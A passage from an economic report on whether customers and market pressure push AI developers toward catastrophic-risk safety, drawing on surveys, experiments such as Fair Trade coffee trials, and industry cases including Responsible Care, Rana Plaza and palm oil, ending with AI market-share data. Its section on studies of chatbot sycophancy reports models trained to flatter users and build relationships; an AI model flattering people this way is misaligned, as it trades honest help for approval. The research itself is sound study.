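Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract customers, partly because majorities in two 2023 surveys said they were concerned about AI risks and supported efforts to make AI safe. In the threshold formula, these answers help to estimate f, the share of revenue that comes from concerned buyers. They help much less in estimating s, the fraction of those buyers who would leave a careless developer, because someone can sincerely worry about AI and still renew the cheapest subscription.

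### What people tell pollsters

For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, asked 3,128 US adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Nine percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that means fewer rules.

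This is strong support for regulation, but the question doesn't mention a developer, price or purchase. It also combines AI safety with data security, so the answers can't show which one respondents had in mind.

Attitudes vary by country. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. About three in five people in emerging economies, a group that includes China, were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. This fits the idea that Chinese laboratories face a more relaxed public at home. But people who trust AI could still react badly if they learned that nobody was keeping it safe. Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese buyers on whether they would pay more, or switch, for a developer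 that takes more care over catastrophic risks.

### Comparing the users of different assistants

The segmentation claim is about differences between customers, so the most useful survey would put the same questions to customers of high-rated and low-rated developers. No published study appears to have compared how much the two groups would pay for catastrophic-risk safety, though a few compare users of different assistants in other ways.

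Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou works at Profound, which sells marketing data about AI assistants. Among people who ranked both products in a pair for trust, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. This order happens to match the three developers' order in the Future of Life Institute's index.

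People who knew of an assistant but did not use it gave the opposite order. Sixty percent ranked Gemini among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. A growing developer has to win over these people, and they seem to trust familiar brands more than highly graded ones.

Among Claude users, the figure was 76%. Zou concludes that smaller companies earn trust through use. That may be right, but people who already trusted Claude were presumably more likely to try it, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

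The published head-to-head rankings cover only Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, none of which comes from a low-rated developer. Zou's data might support a rough comparison, since about 400 respondents had used Grok in the past month and about 190 had used DeepSeek. But only about a dozen relied mainly on DeepSeek, and about as many on Meta AI. Researchers who want to study these companies' most committed customers will have to recruit them specifically.

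Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The median amount users wanted was about $11, and the average was $124.50. The amounts did not differ significantly between users of different tools. This is only weak evidence against the idea that each assistant attracts a different kind of customer, because the question was about the value of AI as a whole and did not mention safety.

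One study, *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), compares a low-rated developer's users with a high-rated one's. It covers users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China. Its questions about DeepSeek include whether the assistant is professional and reliable, whether friends and colleagues think so, and whether the respondent would share ideas and feelings with it. A user could answer yes to all of these without having considered whether DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous abilities.

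### What business buyers ask for

The available surveys of business buyers come largely from investors with a financial stake in the results. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. It concluded that performance mattered more than price, and reported that only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year.

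The two firms disagree about price, perhaps because one asked chief information officers, who approve budgets, and the other asked technical staff, who have to make the product work. Neither firm's ranking includes catastrophic-risk safety, and "security" in this setting usually means protecting the buyer's own data. The rankings don't show that business buyers put catastrophic-risk safety last, since respondents weren't asked to rank it. But both firms wanted to know what drives purchases, so its absence suggests that buyers seldom raise it.

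Neither survey shows whether large companies care more about safety than small ones. Large companies could plausibly apply more pressure even if their managers cared no more, because their compliance departments can require suppliers to publish a safety framework. A company might then put catastrophic-risk safety on its checklist even if no one there had thought much about it.

If only about a tenth of customers change supplier in a year for any reason, as Menlo's figure suggests, then s in the formula is probably small over a single year for a reason as remote as a supplier's weak safety practices. But the figure describes the market in mid-2025, and buyers who never switch supplier may still send new projects elsewhere.

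### What shoppers say and what they pay

Researchers have studied the gap between stated and actual spending longer in ethical shopping than in AI. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) cites a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the retail market. Part of that gap may exist because some shops didn't stock it. But a study of eBay coffee auctions by Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin, also titled *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, likewise began by observing that most people say they will pay extra and that no clear evidence shows they do.

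For several reasons, survey answers overstate buyers' willingness to pay. Respondents spend no money by saying yes, and many want to sound like decent people. The question also draws their attention to a feature that a hurried shopper may never notice. And respondents are usually expected to take the label's claim as true, whereas a shopper has to decide whether to believe it.

To avoid these problems, Hainmueller and colleagues ran their tests in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009, using the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees. In the first test, each store displayed a Fair Trade label on the coffee bins for four weeks and a similar label without the Fair Trade message for another four weeks, in random order. In the second, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout, but for four weeks each cost a dollar more, with a sign that linked the higher price to Fair Trade.

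| | Dearer coffee | Cheaper coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales from the label, at the usual price | about +8% | about +13% |
| Change in sales when the price rose by $1 | about +2% | about −30% |
| Change in sales per 1% rise in price (90% interval) | +0.28% (−1.55% to +2.12%) | −3.32% (−4.26% to −2.38%) |

Buyers of the more expensive coffee seem to have accepted the higher price, although the interval includes a fall in sales of about 13%. Buyers of the cheaper coffee left almost as readily as they would have without the label, judging by past promotions, which suggested that a 1% price rise normally cut sales of a coffee by around 4%. Part of the difference may come from the alternatives on the shelf, because the dollar increase made the cheaper coffee as expensive as most of its neighbours, while another coffee nearby sold at the old price.

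This is market segmentation within a single shop, and it gives the claim some support. If customers of low-rated developers resemble the buyers of the cheaper coffee, they will not pay more for a safer model. But those buyers responded to the label at least as strongly as the others when it didn't raise the price, so they did care about farmers, though not enough to pay a dollar more.

That distinction matters for consumer chatbots because most people use them for free. Only about a quarter of the users surveyed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a paid subscription. A user choosing between two free assistants can pick the safer one without paying more, which is closer to the first coffee test. The second coffee test is a better match for a business that pays for every query and can send it to whichever host charges least.

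The coffee results can also give a rough sense of scale. If adding a label raises sales by 10%, removing it lowers them by about 9%. The developer in the earlier example would then lose about $45 million by refusing the $40 million safety practice, so it would adopt the practice. Hainmueller and colleagues also give a simpler estimate of 8% for the label's effect. At that figure the loss would be about $37 million, and the developer would refuse. Sales responses of this size can pay for cheap precautions but not for long delays to a product.

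AI buyers could easily respond less than coffee buyers. Hainmueller and colleagues describe ethical sourcing as a credence attribute, one that buyers cannot check even after using the product. An independent label lets buyers compare products on such an attribute before they pay. Catastrophic-risk safety is also a credence attribute, but no chatbot displays the Future of Life Institute's grade on its sign-up page. Switching assistants also takes more effort than choosing a different coffee.

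### Paying to protect a stranger

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao tested directly whether buyers will pay to spare other people harm. Participants in their laboratory markets acted as firms, consumers or bystanders who did not trade. Firms could make a product cheaply and cause a bystander to lose money, or spend more on a version that reduced or avoided the loss. Consumers then chose which version to buy, and everyone's earnings depended on these choices.

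In Switzerland, many consumers and firms kept choosing the harmless version, and it sold for a higher price. This generally held when Bartling and colleagues increased competition between sellers or gave consumers less information. In China, the harmful version was significantly more common, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others in comparable decisions outside a market. In both countries, people showed less concern for others as consumers than when choosing how to divide money.

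The Chinese result is probably the best experimental support for the part of the claim about Chinese laboratories. It suggests that people who care about strangers may still ignore them when shopping, and that this is more common in some countries than others. The experiment can't show whether AI buyers differ in the same way, and many customers of Chinese laboratories, particularly those who use open-weight models, live outside China. The difference may not last even in China. In a later laboratory experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that consumers bought a larger share of socially responsible products when their incomes grew.

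Both experiments probably overstate how much people would pay for catastrophic-risk safety, because laboratory consumers who buy the harmful product know that their purchase will make a particular person lose a particular sum. Subscribing to a chatbot with weak safeguards does not itself cause a pandemic. One subscription is also a tiny part of the developer's revenue and will almost certainly not change its policy.

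Suppose a developer has 50 million customers and could install a filter that would prevent an expected 100 deaths a year. If each customer's choice has a one in 50 million chance of deciding whether the developer installs it, switching to a safer rival saves an expected 0.000002 lives a year. A customer who would give $10,000 to save a stranger's life should then pay an extra two cents a year for the safer product, and even one who would give $1 million should pay only $2 extra.

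The same customer could reasonably vote for a law that requires the filter and adds $10 a year to everybody's subscription. The law would cost the 50 million customers $500 million, or $5 million for each of the 100 lives saved, but she would pay only $10 of it. If she would give $1 million to save one life, saving 100 is worth far more to her than $10. So the Gallup respondents who want safety rules aren't necessarily exaggerating their concern, since many of them may want a rule that binds everyone but see little point in paying extra on their own.

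People don't always calculate this way. Some boycott a company because they dislike being associated with it, whatever effect the boycott has. Such boycotts can cause a developer real losses, but they depend on publicity and on how people feel about the company. A quiet failure to test for dangerous abilities may attract no publicity and provoke no such feelings.

### Experiments on features that protect the buyer

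People respond much more to safety when they are the ones at risk. In *Security Update Labels*, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,400 people to choose between imaginary internet-connected devices, each labelled with how long its maker would supply security updates. The length of this guarantee accounted for 31% of the choice for a type of product that people saw as risky, at least twice as much as any other feature, and 20% for one that seemed less risky.

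These percentages show each feature's share of the total effect on a product's appeal, not how much money buyers would pay for it. Researchers measure the difference in appeal between the best and worst version of each feature, then divide it by the sum of those differences for all features. If the best guarantee adds 3 points of appeal over the worst, and the best versions of all the other features together add 7, the guarantee accounts for 30%. Showing people a wider range of prices would make price look more important and the guarantee less so. The choices were also hypothetical, and the label stood out more than it might in a busy shop.

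Insecure devices can also harm strangers. In 2016, attackers used a network of them, called Mirai, to disrupt parts of the internet. Morgner and colleagues did not separate buyers' concern for strangers from concern for their own homes, so we can't tell from the result how much of the buyers' preference would remain if only strangers were at risk.

Zou found a similar interest in self-protection among users of AI assistants. Respondents chose between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither, six times. The plans varied in price, in whether employees could read conversations, in whether the company trained its model on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored material. On average, respondents valued keeping employees from reading their conversations at $11.20 a month, and more for sensitive tasks. Zou left out the cases in which people chose neither plan, so the estimate doesn't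 show when a user would reject both.

The figure is suspiciously large next to the roughly $11 a month that the median user in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would have accepted to give up AI tools. The samples and methods differ, and the average in that study was far higher than the median. Still, it seems unlikely that many people would pay about as much to keep reviewers out of their chats as the entire service is worth to them. Both studies relied on hypothetical payments, so the amounts are best treated as a guide to which features people prefer.

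Zou also found that nearly everyone was concerned about privacy, but that the people who took steps to protect themselves were those who knew a company's policy on using their data. If ignorance also keeps s low for safety, ratings and journalism could raise s, but they would achieve little if buyers know how developers differ and don't mind.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) gets closer to real spending by having participants earn coins worth real money while using a personalised AI service that may leak their data. They then state how much they would pay for a label that guarantees no leak in a second round. The same design could test concern for others instead of privacy if a loss to a stranger replaced the leak.

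*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025), a registered trial, comes closest to testing AI buyers directly. Lee and Yang planned to show about 5,000 American adults ten sets of imaginary AI assistants each and record which they would choose, if any. The trial's description lists type of provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee as features that vary, but not the provider's safety record. Half the participants can also choose an assistant from a public body. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, contains no results. A preference for the public provider might partly reflect a belief that it would be more careful, but it could equally reflect views on privacy or on government.

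Researchers could easily add a safety record to such a trial. For example, one assistant could come from a developer that tests whether its models help with biological weapons, and another from a developer that does not. Researchers could then recruit enough users of Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to see whether they would pay a smaller premium for the tested assistant than users of Claude or ChatGPT would. A premium close to zero in the first group and well above zero in the second would be the clearest support for the segmentation claim that this kind of experiment could give.

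### Buyers who prefer less caution

Some customers may prefer a less cautious product. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users why they had chosen their assistant. Grok users' highest-rated reason was its policy on what it will and won't discuss, and they rated this reason higher than users of any other assistant did. The study concluded that Grok attracts people who find its rivals too restrictive. Only 26 Grok users answered, so their average score of 3.69 has a margin of error of about half a point.

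If such customers are common, they change the result of the differentiation model. Suppose half of all buyers would pay extra for the safe product and half would pay extra to avoid its filters, so that t runs from −0.5 to 0.5, while S stays at 9. Both firms then charge 4.5 and earn 2.25, which is more than twice the 1 that the unsafe firm earned when nobody disliked safety. The unsafe firm would have no reason to be embarrassed by a poor safety grade and might even advertise it.

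The evidence on flattering chatbots is mixed. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They preferred the two that the researchers had trained further on people's earlier ratings, which had also made those models more flattering and more likely to build a relationship with the user. The training made the models wordier too, but length did not explain all of the change in their behaviour. Participants also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, but these payments were again hypothetical.

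*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a limit to this taste for flattery. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and some could consult a chatbot first. People who used a version told to be more flattering found it less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last result was weak.

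The two findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may flatter users about as much as users like. Their standard chatbot already offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Users in their experiment also had decisions to make, whereas users in *PRISM-X* were often chatting about their values or feelings, where agreement may be more welcome. A developer therefore has some commercial reason to make a chatbot agreeable, but little reason to keep increasing the flattery.

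Flattery and frank conversation are also only loosely related to catastrophic risk. A user who wants a chatbot to discuss politics or sex without a lecture will rarely trigger the filter that blocks help with a pathogen. A developer can relax restrictions on conversation and keep that filter, and most customers who came for the freer conversation would probably never notice it.

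## Studies of reputational campaigns in other industries

Surveys and experiments can suggest how buyers would treat a careless developer, but not whether the developer would then change its practices. Chemical companies, clothing brands and palm-oil traders have faced campaigns about harm to people other than their customers, and researchers have measured the results of some of the older campaigns. If the segmentation claim holds in these industries, well-known companies should have changed their practices in response, while obscure ones should not have.

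### Pollution under Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. From 1980 to 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations tend to write environmental codes for industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. In October 1989, the main American chemical association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

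The code listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program became cleaner. Their data came from the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of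 business.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members on this measure, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After adjusting for size and other differences, King and Lenox also found that once the programme began, the average non-member cut its emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before 1990, while the average member cut its emissions only about 2 points faster.

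The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Later estimates, however, put pollution from members' plants about 16% above that of comparable non-member plants. The association introduced outside audits in 2005, but these did not measurably speed up members' progress. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), auditors now visit nearly 1,200 facilities, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without the same figure for non-members, it is unclear whether the programme caused the reduction.

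These results only partly fit the segmentation claim. The companies that joined in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names or brands they recognised, and fewer than 4% recognised the average chemical company. The better-known companies did respond to public anger by joining, but it was the non-members, mostly little-known companies, that sped up their reductions.

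King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn scrutiny to the companies outside it. That would weaken the segmentation claim, because it would mean that pressure reached obscure companies. Regulation is at least as plausible an explanation, since every plant had to report its emissions whether or not its owner was well known. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

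Accidents matter as well as pollution. They cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, so members had their own financial reason to prevent them. The programme may have worked better on accidents than on emissions, because much of the harm from emissions falls on neighbours.

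### Spillovers from chemical accidents

After Bhopal, chemical executives said that an accident at any company would hurt all of them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, checked this against share prices. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, and tracked the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market, and counted any departure from that pattern over the five days after an accident as the accident's effect.

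Shares in the company responsible fell by about 1% on average. The effect on other companies in the same branch of the industry depended on the period.

| Period | Average effect of an accident on other companies' shares |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | about −0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | about −1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | negligible |

In the middle period, a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose $110 million because of an accident at another company's plant. The estimate for the period before Bhopal is the least certain, since only about 4% of the observations date from then. Most of the accidents were small, typically with three or four injuries, and Barnett and King left out Bhopal as too extreme. Their results therefore describe how investors reacted to minor accidents before and after a disaster. A minor accident did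 more damage to the industry once people had a disaster to compare it with.

The decline after 1989 occurred because an accident at a Responsible Care member's plant did less damage to other companies. Membership did not protect a company from other companies' accidents, since members lost about as much as non-members did. Barnett and King think accidents at members' plants did less damage because members gave thousands of plant tours, kept local officials informed and responded quickly when something went wrong, although they did not measure this outreach directly. If they are right, the programme reassured people without making the plants cleaner, and so reduced the pressure on the whole industry. That would also explain why companies joined. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found evidence that they joined to sustain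 a programme that benefited the whole industry, not to gain an advantage that only members received.

For AI, the study undermines the condition that damage to one firm does not spread to others. A chemical company could lose value after a rival's accident even if its own customers had no interest in safety. But a fall in share prices does not show who investors expected to impose the loss. They may have been thinking of regulators, or of insurers, some of which became reluctant to cover any chemical business after Bhopal. As the theory of shared reputation predicts, a company that suffers for a rival's accident also gains little by improving its own plants.

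### Clothing and footwear factories in Indonesia

In the early 1990s, activists and journalists began to publicise low pay at Indonesian factories that made goods for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) estimates the campaigns' effect on wages by comparing foreign-owned and exporting factories in targeted regions or industries with other factories, before and after the campaigns began. An earlier article on the same events, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005), gives average pay by type of factory. The table shows how much a production worker's annual pay rose between 1990 and 1996, in 1996 dollars.

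| Type of factory | Textiles, clothing and footwear | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $154 | $178 | −$24 |
| Foreign-owned | $211 | $101 | $110 |
| Exporting | $263 | $81 | $182 |

Only the difference for exporters is statistically significant. These averages also don't account for where the campaign took place, so Harrison and Scorse then looked at the districts where activists were most active. After controlling for other influences on pay, they found that real wages at foreign-owned and exporting clothing and footwear factories rose 20% to 25% more in those districts than elsewhere. Domestic factories in the same industry did not see this additional increase.

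The campaign appears to have produced a large wage rise in six years. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment, but they did find lower profits, less investment and more closures among small factories. The main weakness of their comparison is that they identified targeted factories by district, so some of these factories may never have supplied a brand that activists criticised. A local boom in export orders could also have raised wages in the same places.

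The factories that raised pay were contractors whose names hardly any shopper would have known. Pressure reached them because they sold to a company that shoppers did know. Suppliers without well-known customers were shielded from it. An AI developer without a reputation of its own could be exposed or shielded, depending on who builds products with its models.

Pressure was uneven even among brands. Activists made Gap and Phillips-Van Heusen notorious for sweatshops but put almost no pressure on Abercrombie & Fitch and Haggar. Barnett and King cite reports that the suppliers of some prominent targets, including Nike, were no worse than those of rivals and sometimes better. Campaigners have good reason to choose famous companies, because the public will pay attention, but the companies with the worst practices can avoid scrutiny as a result. The gains in Indonesia also did not spread far.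 Garment workers' real wages fell between 2001 and 2011 in most countries that produce clothing.

Indonesia's minimum wage law was also harder to enforce at the factories the campaign missed. The minimum wage rose steeply in these years, and Harrison and Scorse estimate that this raised real wages across manufacturing by about 25%, which helped many workers the campaign didn't reach. But by 1995, fewer than 40% of domestic factories paid their production workers an average wage above the minimum, compared with 70% of foreign-owned ones. A law that applies to every company still has to be enforced at those that get little public scrutiny.

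### Contracts after Rana Plaza

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord was a contract, whereas earlier codes of conduct had set standards for factories but left each brand to decide what to do about violations.

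1. Each brand disclosed which factories made its clothes.
2. Independent engineers inspected those factories, published their findings and set a timetable for repairs.
3. The brand had to make sure that the factory could afford the repairs, for example through a loan or a commitment to keep ordering.
4. If a factory still refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
5. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

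The fourth step changes the factory's calculation most. Suppose a factory earns $80,000 a year from each of five brands and needs to spend $250,000 on repairs. If one brand leaves in protest, the factory loses $80,000 a year but may soon find another customer. If all five leave together, it loses $400,000 a year, and none of the other brands in the agreement can replace them. The owner then has a financial reason to make the repairs, even without caring about safety or what shoppers think.

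The last step matters because brands also have a reason to cheat. Once public attention moves on, a brand could save money by quietly buying from a factory that has skipped its repairs. Arbitration makes the promise enforceable even after the bad publicity ends and reputational pressure fades.

The number of lives the Accord saved is harder to estimate than the number of fire doors factories installed, because collapses on the scale of Rana Plaza are rare and because the government and a separate group of mostly North American brands were also inspecting factories. The Accord also reached only the suppliers that brands knew about, so it didn't cover workshops that sewed for the domestic market or took on subcontracted work without telling the brand.

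### Palm oil and buyers who do not ask

Palm oil is the closest parallel to the segmentation claim because its buyers have such different demands. Growers in Indonesia and Malaysia have cleared large areas of rainforest to plant oil palms. Under pressure from environmental groups, European and American food companies promised to stop buying oil linked to deforestation. But India and China are among the largest importers, Indonesia also uses a great deal, and buyers in these markets have shown less demand for certified oil.

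A grower who loses a careful buyer can therefore sell elsewhere. Suppose a region produces 100 tonnes of oil, 70 from old plantations and 30 from newly cleared forest. If careful buyers want 40 tonnes, they can buy it all from the old plantations. Other buyers take the remaining 60 tonnes, and the growers who cleared forest sell as much as before. The careful buyers' own supply is clean, but their choice has not reduced forest clearing. They affect growers only if they want more than the 70 clean tonnes, because they then have to pay extra to get more.

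Even then, the penalty is only the price difference between the two markets. If clean oil sells for $1,000 a tonne and other oil for $980, a grower who clears forest gives up $20 a tonne. That may be much less than the value of the new land.

Pressure has been more promising where it reached the traders who connect palm oil growers to buyers. From 2013, several of the largest traders, including Wilmar, pledged not to buy from growers who cleared forest, whichever country the oil was going to. A trader that supplies both buyers who care about deforestation and buyers who don't can apply the same rule to all its oil. Growers rejected by these traders can still look for a mill or refinery without such a policy, but this is less convenient.

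This case shows how diversion could defeat a campaign, but there is no reliable estimate of how much oil was diverted or how often diversion defeats campaigns. Mills and refineries blend oil from many plantations, so measuring diversion requires tracing a rejected grower's oil through the mixture to a new buyer. A fall in deforestation after the pledges would not show how much was diverted, because palm-oil prices and Indonesian limits on new permits also changed.

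Diverting sales to indifferent buyers would protect an AI developer less than it protects a palm-oil grower. A grower has a fixed harvest and can sell the oil that one buyer refuses to another at a small discount. A developer can usually serve an extra customer without turning another away, so it would have served the indifferent customers anyway. When a careful customer leaves, the developer therefore loses the whole profit on that customer. The exceptions are a developer that is short of chips, which can sell the freed computing time to someone else, and an open-weight developer that earns nothing from its users, which has no profit to lose.

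### Which conditions hold for AI models

Pressure reached unbranded suppliers in Indonesia and Bangladesh because a limited number of brands bought most of what they made. Closed AI developers such as xAI have no equivalent intermediary for the consumers who use their products directly, so thousands of customers would have to act separately. Companies that resell a model or embed it in their own products are closer to the clothing brands, as are the hosts of open-weight models. These hosts could agree to carry only models that had passed certain tests, which would inconvenience customers who do not want to run a model themselves. But anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and become a host, so rejected models could still be offered outside the agreement, just as palm oil could still be sold to buyers who had made no pledge.

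Buyers must also be able to trace a product to its maker. In one respect this is easier for AI than for palm oil, because every unaltered copy of an open-weight model has the same weights, and a host can check which model it has. But a company can fine-tune the model, rename it and put it inside a customer-service product whose users may never learn who trained it. A bank that buys software built on another company's model has to know who developed that model before it can put pressure on the developer, just as a brand has to know its suppliers.

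AI developers may share a reputation to some extent, which would give the careful ones a reason to restrain the rest. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that companies with a shared reputation may find it cheaper to improve their public relations than their safety. Outsiders could at least measure chemical companies' emissions, whereas nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable measure for most catastrophic risks.

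The condition that AI most clearly lacks is a penalty for members who break the rules. Developers' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that each company writes its own commitments and can weaken them later. The American nuclear industry did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Twice the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite research that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and they attribute this largely to the regulator behind it. King writes more generally in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation,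 and evaluate compliance impartially.

As in nuclear power, a small number of companies matter most in AI. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers compete fiercely and have more to gain from a rival's delay. They would also struggle to punish one another directly, since competition law often prevents competitors from agreeing on penalties. A regulator could impose penalties instead, as in the nuclear case, but only on developers within its jurisdiction.

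Buyers can use contracts to impose conditions on suppliers in other countries, which is why European brands could make a factory in Dhaka install fire doors. A European company that pays a Chinese laboratory for access to a model could also insist on independent safety tests and end the contract if the laboratory refused. If the company downloads the same model for free, it has no contract in which to require the tests and no payments to withhold.

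## Market data on who uses models from low-rated developers

Enough companies now download Chinese models for free, or rent them from Western hosts, to show up in market data. Depending on the measure, Chinese or open-weight models have from about 6% to 69% of the market. Hardly any of this data records why a buyer chose a model, so it can't directly show whether the buyer cares about safety. But it can help show whether low-rated developers serve a separate set of customers or the same companies that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI.

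### Requests, tokens, spending and customers

The highest figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In the week to 20 September 2026, models from Chinese laboratories processed 69% of OpenRouter's tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In the week of 16 November, 51.5% of text requests went to models from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Tencent, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models). The lower November figure is not evidence of a decline, because it covers fewer companies and counts requests instead of tokens.

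A model's share of requests, tokens and spending can differ widely. For example, a company might send 900 routine requests of 2,000 tokens each to a model that costs $0.30 per million tokens, and 100 difficult requests of 50,000 tokens each to a model that costs $8 per million. The cheaper model would account for 90% of the requests, 26% of the tokens and about 1% of the spending.

Those prices are realistic. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), an outside estimate for four weeks in March and April, puts the average price at $0.30 per million tokens for DeepSeek and $7.95 for Anthropic. Its estimates for the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are as follows.

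| Developer | Share of OpenRouter tokens | Share of OpenRouter spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Meta | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| xAI | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Mistral | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three high-rated developers had 35% of the tokens and 78% of the spending, while the six low-rated ones had 26% of the tokens and 11% of the spending. Three Chinese developers that the institute doesn't grade, Xiaomi, MiniMax and StepFun, had another 27% of the tokens. A figure for all Chinese laboratories, such as the 69% in September, therefore overstates the use of models from low-rated developers.

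OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) describes a service for more than 5 million developers, and its main attraction is that they can switch models easily. Its data leave out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from a developer or run models on their own chips. Spending on the marketplace is also fairly small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. If OpenRouter still takes the 5.5% fee it charged in 2025, its customers were buying about $2.5 billion of AI a year. Menlo Ventures put business spending on this kind of access at $8.4 billion by mid-2025, and the market has grown a great deal since.

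Vercel, which runs web applications for other businesses, operates a similar service for finished products. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) accounted for 36% of the service's tokens in July but 8.6% of spending. Anthropic accounted for 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. An Anthropic token therefore cost about nine times as much, on average, as one from the open-weight group. Vercel calculates spending from developers' list prices, so private discounts would change the result.

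Ramp manages expenses for American businesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that in July, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought any AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. By comparison, 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. The measure counts customers, so a company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. It misses companies that run open models on their own machines and includes some that use only American open models.

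| Source and period (2026) | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, week to 20 September | Tokens, all Chinese laboratories | 69% |
| OpenRouter, week of 16 November | Text requests, four Chinese developers | 51.5% |
| Vercel, July | Tokens, four open-weight developers | 36% |
| Vercel, July | Spending, the same four developers | 8.6% |
| Ramp, July | Businesses that pay for an open-model platform | 6.1% |

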